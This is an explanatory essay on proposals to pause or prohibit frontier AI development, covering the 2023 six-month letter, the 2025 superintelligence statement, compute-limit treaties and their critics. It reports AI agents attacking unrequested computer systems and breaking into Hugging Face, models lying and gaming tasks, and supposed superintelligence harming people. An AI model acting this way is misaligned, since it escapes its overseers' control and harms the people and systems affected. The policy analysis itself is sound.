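# Short AI timelines as the case for pausing AI, and the reply that it is too late

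## What a pause would stop, and how the time left enters the argument

An AI pause is a temporary halt to a defined kind of AI development, usually the training of models above a set size. Campaigners and scientists have asked for one since 2023, and in 2026 the head of a leading AI company began to argue for slowing down, though not for stopping. Their main reason is that AI may match or exceed people at most intellectual work within a few years, and nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe. Many opponents of a pause accept that forecast but argue that, with so few years left, a halt would come too late, hand rivals the lead, or be impossible to enforce in time.

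Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at essentially all intellectual tasks. People with "short timelines" expect AI that can at least match people within a few years. The columnist John Thornhill wrote in *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the heads of the biggest AI companies are convinced machines will soon surpass human intelligence. Some forecasters put dates on a narrower milestone, when AI can automate AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cited independent experts whose median dates for this milestone ranged from 2028 to 2033.

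That milestone matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors, so that progress speeds itself up. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described the degrees of this in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). At the mild end, AI companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data. At the far end, which Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, each model would build the next without any human intervention or understanding.

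AI cannot yet do that, but Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by late 2026 it was surpassing people "in domain after domain". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) attributes drastically faster progress since about the summer to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

### How developers make a model, and where a halt could bite

A frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given time, is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, divides the development of such a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data. Pre-training, the big training run, comes next. Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in data centres process the data for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts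 the weights when the model makes mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the model, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems and penalising wrong ones. They then connect it to tools such as a web browser, use it inside the company or sell access to it, and keep updating it.

Pre-training is the easiest stage to halt, because nobody can do it at the frontier without thousands of expensive chips. Most proposals therefore set their limits in compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, drafted a treaty with two such limits. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model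 from 2025, took about four times as much compute.

The later stages of development are harder to pause. Since January 2025, a growing share of the gains has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. This method, called distillation, is cheap and spreads existing abilities, though it cannot advance the frontier. A pause also cannot withdraw an open-weight model, because the developer has already published its weights for anyone with the hardware to run or modify.

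In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making an AI system's aims match what people intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei explained the decision. Research at the company continued during the delay. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, modelled the effect and found that it pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. This suggests that pausing one stage of development while the others continue may delay dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the pause.

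A cap on compute would also let some progress through, because researchers keep finding better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a run at a fixed cap would achieve after *n* years what would have taken 3ⁿ times as many operations at the start, or 243 times as many after five years. After a little over four years (3^4.2 is about 100), a run of 10²² operations, small enough to escape monitoring altogether, could match what a run at the forbidden limit, 100 times larger, could do when the treaty began. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that a compute limit by itself will not pause AI development. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, though they admit that they dislike having to.

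### Four ways in which the proposals differ

People use "pause" for plans that have little in common, so they have often misunderstood each other when arguing about one. It helps to ask what each plan halts, whom it binds, how long it lasts and what ends it.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technological risk, called for a halt only to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The request did not cover other AI research or products already on the market, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). A 2025 statement, reproduced in full in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, instead targets superintelligence itself, whatever the size of the training run.

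A unilateral pause covers one company or country, while a coordinated pause covers all the main competitors at once. A pause imposed by law or an agreement is a moratorium. A unilateral pause can lead to a coordinated one. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and American negotiators then to try very hard for an international deal.

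People have thought least about how a halt would end. Finke reviewed eight existing arms-control and environmental agreements and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty once its purpose was met. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it can arrive before the danger has lessened. Developers who expect the halt to lapse can also use the time to build up an overhang, which is unused capacity, such as chips or better algorithms, that allows a jump in AI capabilities when the halt ends. A test based on real progress in safety would track the danger better, but governments could argue for years over whether anyone had passed it. Finke's compromise is a five-year term during which a new body works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end.

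| Proposal | What it halts | Whom it binds | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause (2023) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI developers, with a government moratorium if they do not act quickly | At least six months | The term runs out |
| Conditional prohibition (2025) | Development of superintelligence | Everyone, by implication | No fixed term | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
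| Pacing (2026) | Nothing outright; a markedly more capable model waits 60 to 90 days before it helps to improve later ones | Frontier AI companies under US law, and other countries if they agree | As long as the rules stand | Each wait lapses on schedule, unless a regulator lengthens it |

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development, and Amodei says explicitly that it does not mean halting training. Some supporters of a halt consider this a fatal flaw. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares pacing to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the driver ought to stop the car. Häggström had earlier put the lower speed at 50, but withdrew that figure as too generous after Amodei's second essay committed Anthropic to a wait of only 14 days.

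### The argument for halting now

Stripped of its variations, the case runs like this:

1. Dangerous AI systems may arrive within a few years.
2. Safety work and institutions will not be ready by then.
3. A halt would buy the missing time.
4. So AI development should halt now.

The opening premise combines a forecast about AI's abilities with a claim about its danger, and a person can accept one without the other. Some people who have built these systems accept both. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A person can accept the premise without believing anything that strong, because it contains the word "may". Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt,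 because governments act on risks hundreds of times smaller in fields such as nuclear power.

The strongest evidence for the claim that safety work will not be ready comes from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. In a post that Smith also quotes, he wrote that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. Estimates of how much more time is needed differ. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks it would take many years.

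A halt would buy time, but that alone doesn't justify halting now, because a halt next year would buy time too. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so it is wiser to stop early than to stop too late. Amodei holds that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. On that view, a month's delay becomes more valuable as models improve, until they become dangerous.

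Having less time left makes a pause seem more necessary but also harder to enforce. Let *T* be the time until the decisive moment, after which a halt could no longer prevent the harm, and let *S* be the time that safety work and institutions still need. If *S* is longer than *T*, a halt has to last at least as long as the shortfall, *S − T*, and longer if it also slows safety work. Let *E* be the enforcement lead time, the time between deciding on a pause and being able to detect and stop violations. The halt can succeed only if *E* is shorter than *T*. If a forecaster cuts *T* from ten years to two, the shortfall grows by eight years and a pause looks far more urgent, but there are also eight fewer years to build the means to enforce it.

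### Three replies that accept the forecast

Opponents who share the short timelines mostly aim at the claim that a halt would buy the missing time.

Some reply that if one country pauses and another carries on, the second gains the time. Scher and colleagues accept this point about a unilateral pause. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American halt, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a halt by the United States and China alone. Short timelines make the problem worse, because a lead of several months could settle who reaches AGI first if it is two years off, but hardly matters if it is 20 years off. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he holds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His other reasons are separate. He argues that AI will bring great benefits,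 which a pause would delay, and that developers can build it safely, which is closer to denying that safety work will fall short. The reply about rivals has much less force against a coordinated pause, provided that each party can check that the others are keeping to it.

According to the reply that it is too late, a pause would fail even if every developer obeyed it, because the dangerous models, or the means of making them, already exist and a ban on new training runs would leave them in use. Scher and colleagues conceded in November 2025 that once someone has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm or substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training. That would take more invasive measures than their draft treaty contains. Ten months later, Amodei reported that recursive self-improvement was starting across the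 industry. Full self-improvement had not arrived, so the concession does not yet defeat the treaty proposal, but AI was closer to the point where the draft's measures would be inadequate.

An opponent can also accept that a halt would work if everyone kept to it, but deny that anyone could enforce it soon enough. Under the draft treaty, governments would have to locate the world's existing AI chips, track new ones, put inspectors in data centres and monitor researchers. In the terms used above, *E* may be longer than *T*. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they suggest building up to it in stages, which would take time that short timelines may not leave.

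### Critics who reject the forecast or the danger

All three replies are disagreements among people who think that dangerous AI may be close. Others do not accept that premise. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, contends that AI firms are using unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while they seek more influence over regulation. If Ahmed is right about the warnings, a pause is not needed to gain time, and it hardly matters whether China would join one.

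At the start of 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave credible support to doubts about the forecast. Its scenarios for 2030 ranged from stagnation to faster progress, and it judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control. But its evidence stopped in December 2025. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. That is one executive's estimate, and the incident did little damage, but it makes the danger harder to dismiss outright than it was a year earlier.

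People can distrust the companies without sharing that dismissal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, and wants regulation to change the incentives. But Karpf objects to letting the head of the leading company decide how fast every company should develop AI.

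## The 2023 letter asking for six months

The Future of Life Institute dated its open letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute called for a public and verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems stronger than GPT-4. It wanted all the main developers to take part, and governments to impose a moratorium if that failed.

The time had a purpose. AI companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors overseeing them, and any system that followed the protocols would have to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers would turn to making existing models more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. Meanwhile developers would help policymakers to create:

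- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other ways to tell real media from synthetic
- a system of auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

Kahn (2023), reporting on the letter for Fortune in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, noted that it did not define a model's "power" or say how the pause would be verified. The Future of Life Institute's FAQ addressed the first point by suggesting a limit on the compute in a training run. But OpenAI had published unusually little about how it made GPT-4, so a competitor could not easily tell whether its own run was over the limit. The lack of a verification method was a bigger problem. The tracking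 of computing power was among the things to be built during the pause, so the institute was asking for a verifiable halt before anyone could verify one.

### How far the case relied on short timelines

The letter gives no date for AGI, and a reader who thought AGI was 30 years away could accept its main argument. It argues that companies were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control. Developers should therefore build powerful systems only once they had good grounds to believe that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable.

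The letter also asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate every job, build nonhuman minds that might replace them, or risk losing control of civilisation. The worry about propaganda applied to models already on sale, while replacement by nonhuman minds would take far stronger ones. To argue that the matter was urgent, the institute cited OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems and to limit the growth of compute, and said that point had come.

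The Future of Life Institute was more open about its forecast in its FAQ. It assumed that AGI was possible and would come "sooner than many expected", but acknowledged that this might be wrong. For readers who thought AGI was hype, it gave an argument that didn't depend on a forecast. For example, researchers had shown in 2022 that a model built to find medicines could be used to design new biochemical weapons.

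Max Tegmark, the institute's president, relied much more on short timelines six months later. In an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, he cited a prediction of AGI in 2026 and superintelligence within a year of it. He said company leaders and senior researchers had shortened their own estimates from decades to a year or two. He did not claim to know the date. The shortest of those estimates were wrong, since nobody had AGI by the end of 2024. The 2026 date has held up much better than "decades", given how far AI had come by late 2026.

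### Who signed, and what they wanted

The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists in AI, and the heads of several non-profits. Everyone else saw it only when asked to sign. Kahn reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Two days later the count had passed 1,800, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

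Later counts of the signatures conflict. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports more than 50,000 in under two months. The institute claimed "more than 30,000" in September 2023, and the counter on the letter's page stood at 31,810 in August 2026. The larger number may include unchecked names. Some early signatures were false. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, someone had signed the names of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the institute then began to verify each new name.

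Not everyone who signed the letter, which drew 30,000 signatures, did so to support a pause. In the spring of 2023, Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month halt, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". But they all believed that companies were moving too fast. Some wanted to alert regulators or the public, and the neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter would make it easier for companies to justify being cautious. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that the sample is small and self-selected, but the respondents were among the experts whose names gave the letter credibility.

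Musk's signature was easy to criticize. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, and some people suspected an attempt to slow down OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded and then left. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. But Musk had registered X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, 13 days before the date on the letter, according to a news report quoted in the forum discussion under Stein-Perlman (2023), *FLI open letter*. In June he told a technology conference in France that he had never thought anyone would agree to the pause and had only wanted to put his view on record (Fortune, 2023). He launched the company in July (Fortune, 2023). In 2024 it took 122 days to turn an abandoned factory in Memphis into what Booth (2025) calls the world's largest supercomputer.

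None of this counts against the letter's argument, which doesn't depend on Musk's signature. If anything, Musk is an example of the race the letter described, because he publicly favoured a pause and then built a giant AI company.

### Critics who thought the danger speculative

Some of the angriest critics were researchers whom the letter cited. Its first footnote listed "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of ever-larger language models. The paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply on 31 March. In its summary, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argues that the harms of AI are already here and come from the people and corporations that deploy it, so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the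 letter's proposals, such as watermarking, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).

They also objected to the institute behind the letter. In an extract posted by Axbom (2023), they called it longtermist, a label for people who give great moral weight to the far future, and associated it with a vision of colonising space and creating trillions of digital people. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring the harms AI was already doing was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

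Tegmark replied that short-term and long-term risks both deserved to be taken seriously, and that citing a paper for one sentence did not imply that its authors endorsed the letter. In the FAQ, the institute listed rules on present harms that it had supported, including the European Union's AI Act. That support answers the charge of indifference, but not the worry that talk of future minds would draw attention away from present harms. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher cited in the letter, gave a reason to doubt that short-term and long-term risks are so separate. She argued in her work that AI already in use could affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change without coming near human-level intelligence.

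Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the most detailed version of the criticism in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. For each fear in the letter, they named a real problem it omitted. They argued that disinformation is easy to produce but hard to spread, so the letter should have warned about people trusting careless output. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41. On jobs, they expected AI to shift power from workers to a few companies, and pointed to the workers who had filtered toxic material out of ChatGPT for less than $2 an hour. On loss of control, they thought hackers taking over AI assistants were a much more immediate threat than rogue machines.

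Kapoor and Narayanan were right that a pause on new training would have done nothing about any of this, because the institute had deliberately left existing products alone. Their doubts about the remaining risk in the letter, loss of control, have not held up. The 2026 attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents was a small example of what Kapoor and Narayanan had treated as science fiction.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that nobody could contain this technology as governments contain nuclear weapons, because language models cost far less to build, the know-how was widespread, and a compressed version of Meta's LLaMA model already ran on a 2020 laptop with abilities in the class of GPT-3. But GPT-3 was a generation behind the frontier. Nobody can recall an old model that fits on a laptop, but that doesn't show that nobody could stop the next big training run, which needed thousands of chips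 that few companies owned. They were more convincing when they observed that bigger models were no longer the main source of new abilities, and that developers were getting more from connecting models to other software, which a cap on training wouldn't restrict.

### Objections from people building AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar point about the cap. He told an audience at MIT in April that the letter lacked most of the "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). An early version had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, but Altman said the company wasn't and wouldn't be for some time. He said it was building other things on top of GPT-4, and that these raised safety issues the letter had "totally left out" (The Decoder, *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*).

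If Altman was telling the truth, the objection is serious. OpenAI, the leading developer, was not training anything above the letter's threshold in spring 2023, so it could have joined the pause, given up almost nothing, and continued the work that Altman himself thought needed attention. A halt of at least six months might still have bound OpenAI later if someone had extended it, and it would have bound any competitor trying to overtake GPT-4.

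Altman did not dispute the danger. In February he had written that OpenAI would operate as if the risks were existential, a passage quoted in Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023). In May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic signed it too. As Meyer (2023) noted in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, the 22-word statement was no more nuanced than the March letter, but it did not call for a pause. Company leaders seem to have been willing to sign a warning about AI but not a request to pause it.

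Other objectors thought a pause wrong in principle. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning who runs Landing AI, called it "a terrible idea", Kahn reported. Ng saw AI helping people in education, health care and food, and doubted that anyone could carry out a moratorium without government enforcement. He thought that letting governments halt technologies they did not understand would set a terrible precedent and harm competition. LeCun, whose signature had been faked, sided with Ng in an online discussion that April and argued that governments should regulate AI products and leave research alone.

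LeCun's distinction works only if research is harmless until somebody sells the result. The letter warned of systems that their makers could not control, and such a system could do damage while still in the laboratory. Albergotti asked Tegmark whether a safety test on a finished AI would come too late. Tegmark replied that biologists who want to make a dangerous virus work under strict government oversight long before there is a product, and that AI research could be overseen the same way.

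Ng's point about enforcement was fair, although the institute had partly conceded it by asking for a government moratorium as a fallback. The institute believed that AI companies would like a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to take one alone, and that a joint public commitment would relieve that pressure. It also held that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Under the letter's terms, schools and hospitals could have kept using GPT-4, and a pause would have delayed only the benefits that needed a stronger system.

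### Yudkowsky's case that six months was far too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent 20 years warning about superhuman AI, refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that six months would be better than nothing, but that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Getting from the first idea of AI to the models of 2023 had taken more than 60 years, and he argued that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. He also argued that humanity could not learn by trial and error, because the first serious mistake would kill everybody.

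Thirty years is 60 times as long as the letter's pause, so Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the large clusters of AI chips and track every chip sold. They would also cap the computing power for any training run and lower the cap as algorithms improved, because better algorithms would let developers train more capable systems under a fixed cap. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, Yudkowsky thought the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

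Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky denied it in notes added over the next two days. He said he meant conventional strikes, which treaty members should be prepared to carry out even if the target country threatened nuclear retaliation. He conceded that attacking a country that had never signed the treaty would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

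Readers argued over the plan in a forum thread, *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* (2023). One added the example of Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected nuclear site in Syria and noted that neither attack had led to war. Another replied that both times a nuclear power had hit a country without nuclear weapons, which would not be true of a strike on China. A third thought the plan was sensible for someone who put the chance of doom above 99%, but "absolutely insane" for someone who, like most AI experts, put it below 20%.

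That last argument is too quick. If a treaty cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 5% but raised the risk of nuclear war by five percentage points (these numbers are invented), many people would accept it, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. To reject such a treaty, the critic has to believe that it would do little to reduce the risk from AI or that the strikes would raise the risk of nuclear war by much more than five points. The critic clearly believed the second, and called bombing Chinese data centres "suicidal". So the disagreement was as much about how China would respond as about how likely AI was to cause extinction.

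### Whether six months suited the tasks

The letter's schedule can seem unrealistic even to people who don't share Yudkowsky's estimate. The Future of Life Institute admitted within days that the government measures on its list would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but it hoped a pause would channel the political will to begin them. That is a reasonable defence of the list, but it weakens the case for six months, because the pause could have ended with most of the work undone.

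Later events give a rough idea of how long some of the tasks take. The European Union had a draft AI law before the letter appeared, but its parliament did not pass the law until March 2024, a year after the letter. Britain's AI summit, the first global meeting of its kind, opened in November 2023, more than five weeks after a six-month pause would have ended. Both efforts had government support. Creating a regulator from nothing would presumably have taken longer.

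The safety protocols were the hardest item, because they depended on science that did not exist. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, wrote in September 2023 that nobody had found a way to stop language models from making things up or to guarantee that they would behave ethically. More than three years after the letter, Hubinger admitted that Anthropic still lacked a plan. If Amodei is right about the models of 2023, six months of work on GPT-4 would not have taught researchers much about stronger systems either. The words "at least" allowed an extension, but the letter gave no test for deciding on one. Other critics raised the problem of overhang.

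Watermarking and a register of large computing clusters look more achievable. Tegmark pointed out to Albergotti that few companies make the chips and that the data centres are visible from space. A proposal to set up a register during a six-month pause and then decide what to do next would have been much more modest and would have fitted its deadline.

### September 2023

The six months ended on 22 September without a pause. In that time Meta had released a series of AI models and features and was reportedly working on a chatbot to match OpenAI's best, and OpenAI had given its GPT models the ability to hear and see. Gizmodo's *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI* (2023) presented all this as defiance. Little of it broke the letter's terms, which covered the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, not new features or attempts to catch up. The race that the letter described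 had continued, largely through work that the letter did not ask labs to pause.

Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said the key goal had been to make people feel safe asking whether to slow down, without being called scaremongers. He gave the same account in an interview reposted as AIPressRoom's *Six months on from the “pause” letter*, where he spoke of moving the Overton window, the range of views people can voice in public without ridicule. Tegmark had an obvious motive to say this after the letter's main request failed, but his account is easier to believe because Struckman and Kupiec heard much the same from signatories in the spring, before anyone needed an excuse.

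It is harder to show that the letter caused the change in mood. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organisers had failed to get a pause but might be succeeding in a longer effort to slow AI down, and credited the letter with making it normal to express deep fears about AI. Voters were telling pollsters about their worries, and regulators were hurrying to finish new rules. But millions of people were also using ChatGPT for the first time in those months, and that alone might have alarmed many of them.

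*As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, gives signatories' verdicts on the letter. Bengio welcomed the alarm and found governments open to discussion. Russell wrote that governments had at last read the warning, and hoped it was not too late. Marcus was less impressed. He said there had been a lot of talk and many photo opportunities but no new laws, and that no big company had committed to openness about its training data. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that the steering wheel and brakes for AI did not yet exist. He spoke to Axios of "slowing down" AI through the upcoming British summit, a more modest aim than the pause the letter had requested.

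Some people feared the letter would backfire. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that its authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. The extinction statement is evidence against that loss of credibility, since the heads of leading laboratories endorsed its starker warning only two months later. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post reported a worry that the letter would look like crying wolf and that nobody would listen the next time. That hasn't happened either, since the institute collected far more signatures for its 2025 statement against superintelligence, which asked for much more.

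The letter's warning of an uncontrolled race has held up best. A year after publication, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that AI companies had if anything sped up, investing vast sums in infrastructure for larger models while acknowledging the risks in interviews and Senate hearings. Governments had started to act, but the technology had moved faster. Aguirre no longer relied on the companies to restrain themselves and concluded that lawmakers would have to impose safety measures on them.

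## The call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe

Two and a half years after asking for a six-month pause, the same campaigners asked for a ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would be lifted only once there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 800 AI experts and public figures had signed the statement by its release on 22 October 2025, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025).

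In a short preamble, the institute notes that many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence "in the coming decade". This describes the companies' plans, and signatories need not share the forecast. A ban on superintelligence alone restricts almost nothing while the technology is out of reach, so someone who expects it in 2060 can sign as readily as someone who expects it in 2028. The 2023 letter was harder for people with long timelines to support, because it would have stopped training runs that companies could otherwise have started at once.

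However, the statement doesn't specify what anyone should stop doing now. The 2023 letter set its limit at GPT-4, which a company could at least try to compare with its next model. The 2025 statement set its limit at a system that nobody had built, so a developer could keep training stronger models for years and maintain that none of them was superintelligent. Even the Future of Life Institute's own definitions differ. In the statement's preamble, superintelligence significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the institute's press release required only "most" tasks, which AI will achieve sooner.

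The pause in the 2023 letter would have ended after six months unless somebody extended it, whereas the ban proposed in 2025 would continue until somebody showed that it should end. Stuart Russell, who signed both appeals, called the new proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. In the same press release, Max Tegmark said that experts "want to ban it". Russell's description is fair if developers can meet the conditions in a reasonable time, but Tegmark's is more accurate if they can't.

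### Who signed, and what they would accept

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, and Prince Harry and Meghan.

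Most of the public who signed did so early. The Future of Life Institute reported almost 65,000 signatures in its October 2025 newsletter, and the statement's counter had reached only 71,390 by late July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. A list of open letters on the institute's website shows 134,015, nearly twice as many, with no explanation of the difference. The lower figure seems safer to use because it comes with a breakdown.

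The signatories disagree about whether superintelligence should ever be built. Bengio spoke of working out how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he sees the ban as a step toward building it. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary. Proof of safety would satisfy Bengio but might not satisfy Moore. The second condition gives people like Moore a say, because the public could reject a superintelligence even if every scientist considered it safe.

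American polls suggest this condition would be hard to meet at present. In a national poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which is a stretch, since people can reject an unregulated industry without rejecting a race, and some of the 95% may have had no opinion. In March 2026, 69% of 1,004 likely voters favoured a conditional prohibition, according to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, and Finke notes that data on public attitudes is sparse in most countries.

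### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction

The one-sentence statement leaves out the argument that superintelligence would be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had published the starkest version of that argument a month earlier in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues quote the book's thesis that building superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", and anything like present understanding, would lead to human extinction. All of them belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Scher and colleagues set out the case for alarm in the paper containing their draft treaty.

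The case begins with how developers make a model. A programmer can look for the faulty line in ordinary software, but a model consists of hundreds of billions or trillions of weights that an automated process has adjusted. Nobody can tell from the weights why the model made a particular choice or how it would act in a situation unlike its training, and nobody can set them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Models are also getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks, so developers are building agents whose goals they can neither choose precisely nor check.

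Scher and colleagues then point to problems that ought to be much easier than aligning a superintelligence. Users can still "jailbreak" leading models by wording a request so that the model does what its developer tried to prevent. Models also lie to users and find ways to score well on a task without doing it, despite their developers' best efforts. The hardest alignment problems would probably appear only when an AI was too powerful for humanity to recover from a failure. Such an AI might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that did not include human survival.

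The step from misbehaving models to extinction is the most disputed. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4 seemed to understand and act on human morality about as well as an ordinary adult, so the old fear that nobody could convey human values to a machine was exaggerated. He saw no strong reason for a model's motives to carry over to new situations less well than its other traits. But knowing what people value is different from being motivated by it, and a model that lies to its users may know that they would object.

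Barnett's optimism has since become harder to defend. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) concluded that companies had already lost control of their products. The break-in is good evidence that training does not reliably produce agents that stay within their instructions, but it is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone, a claim that still rests mainly on argument.

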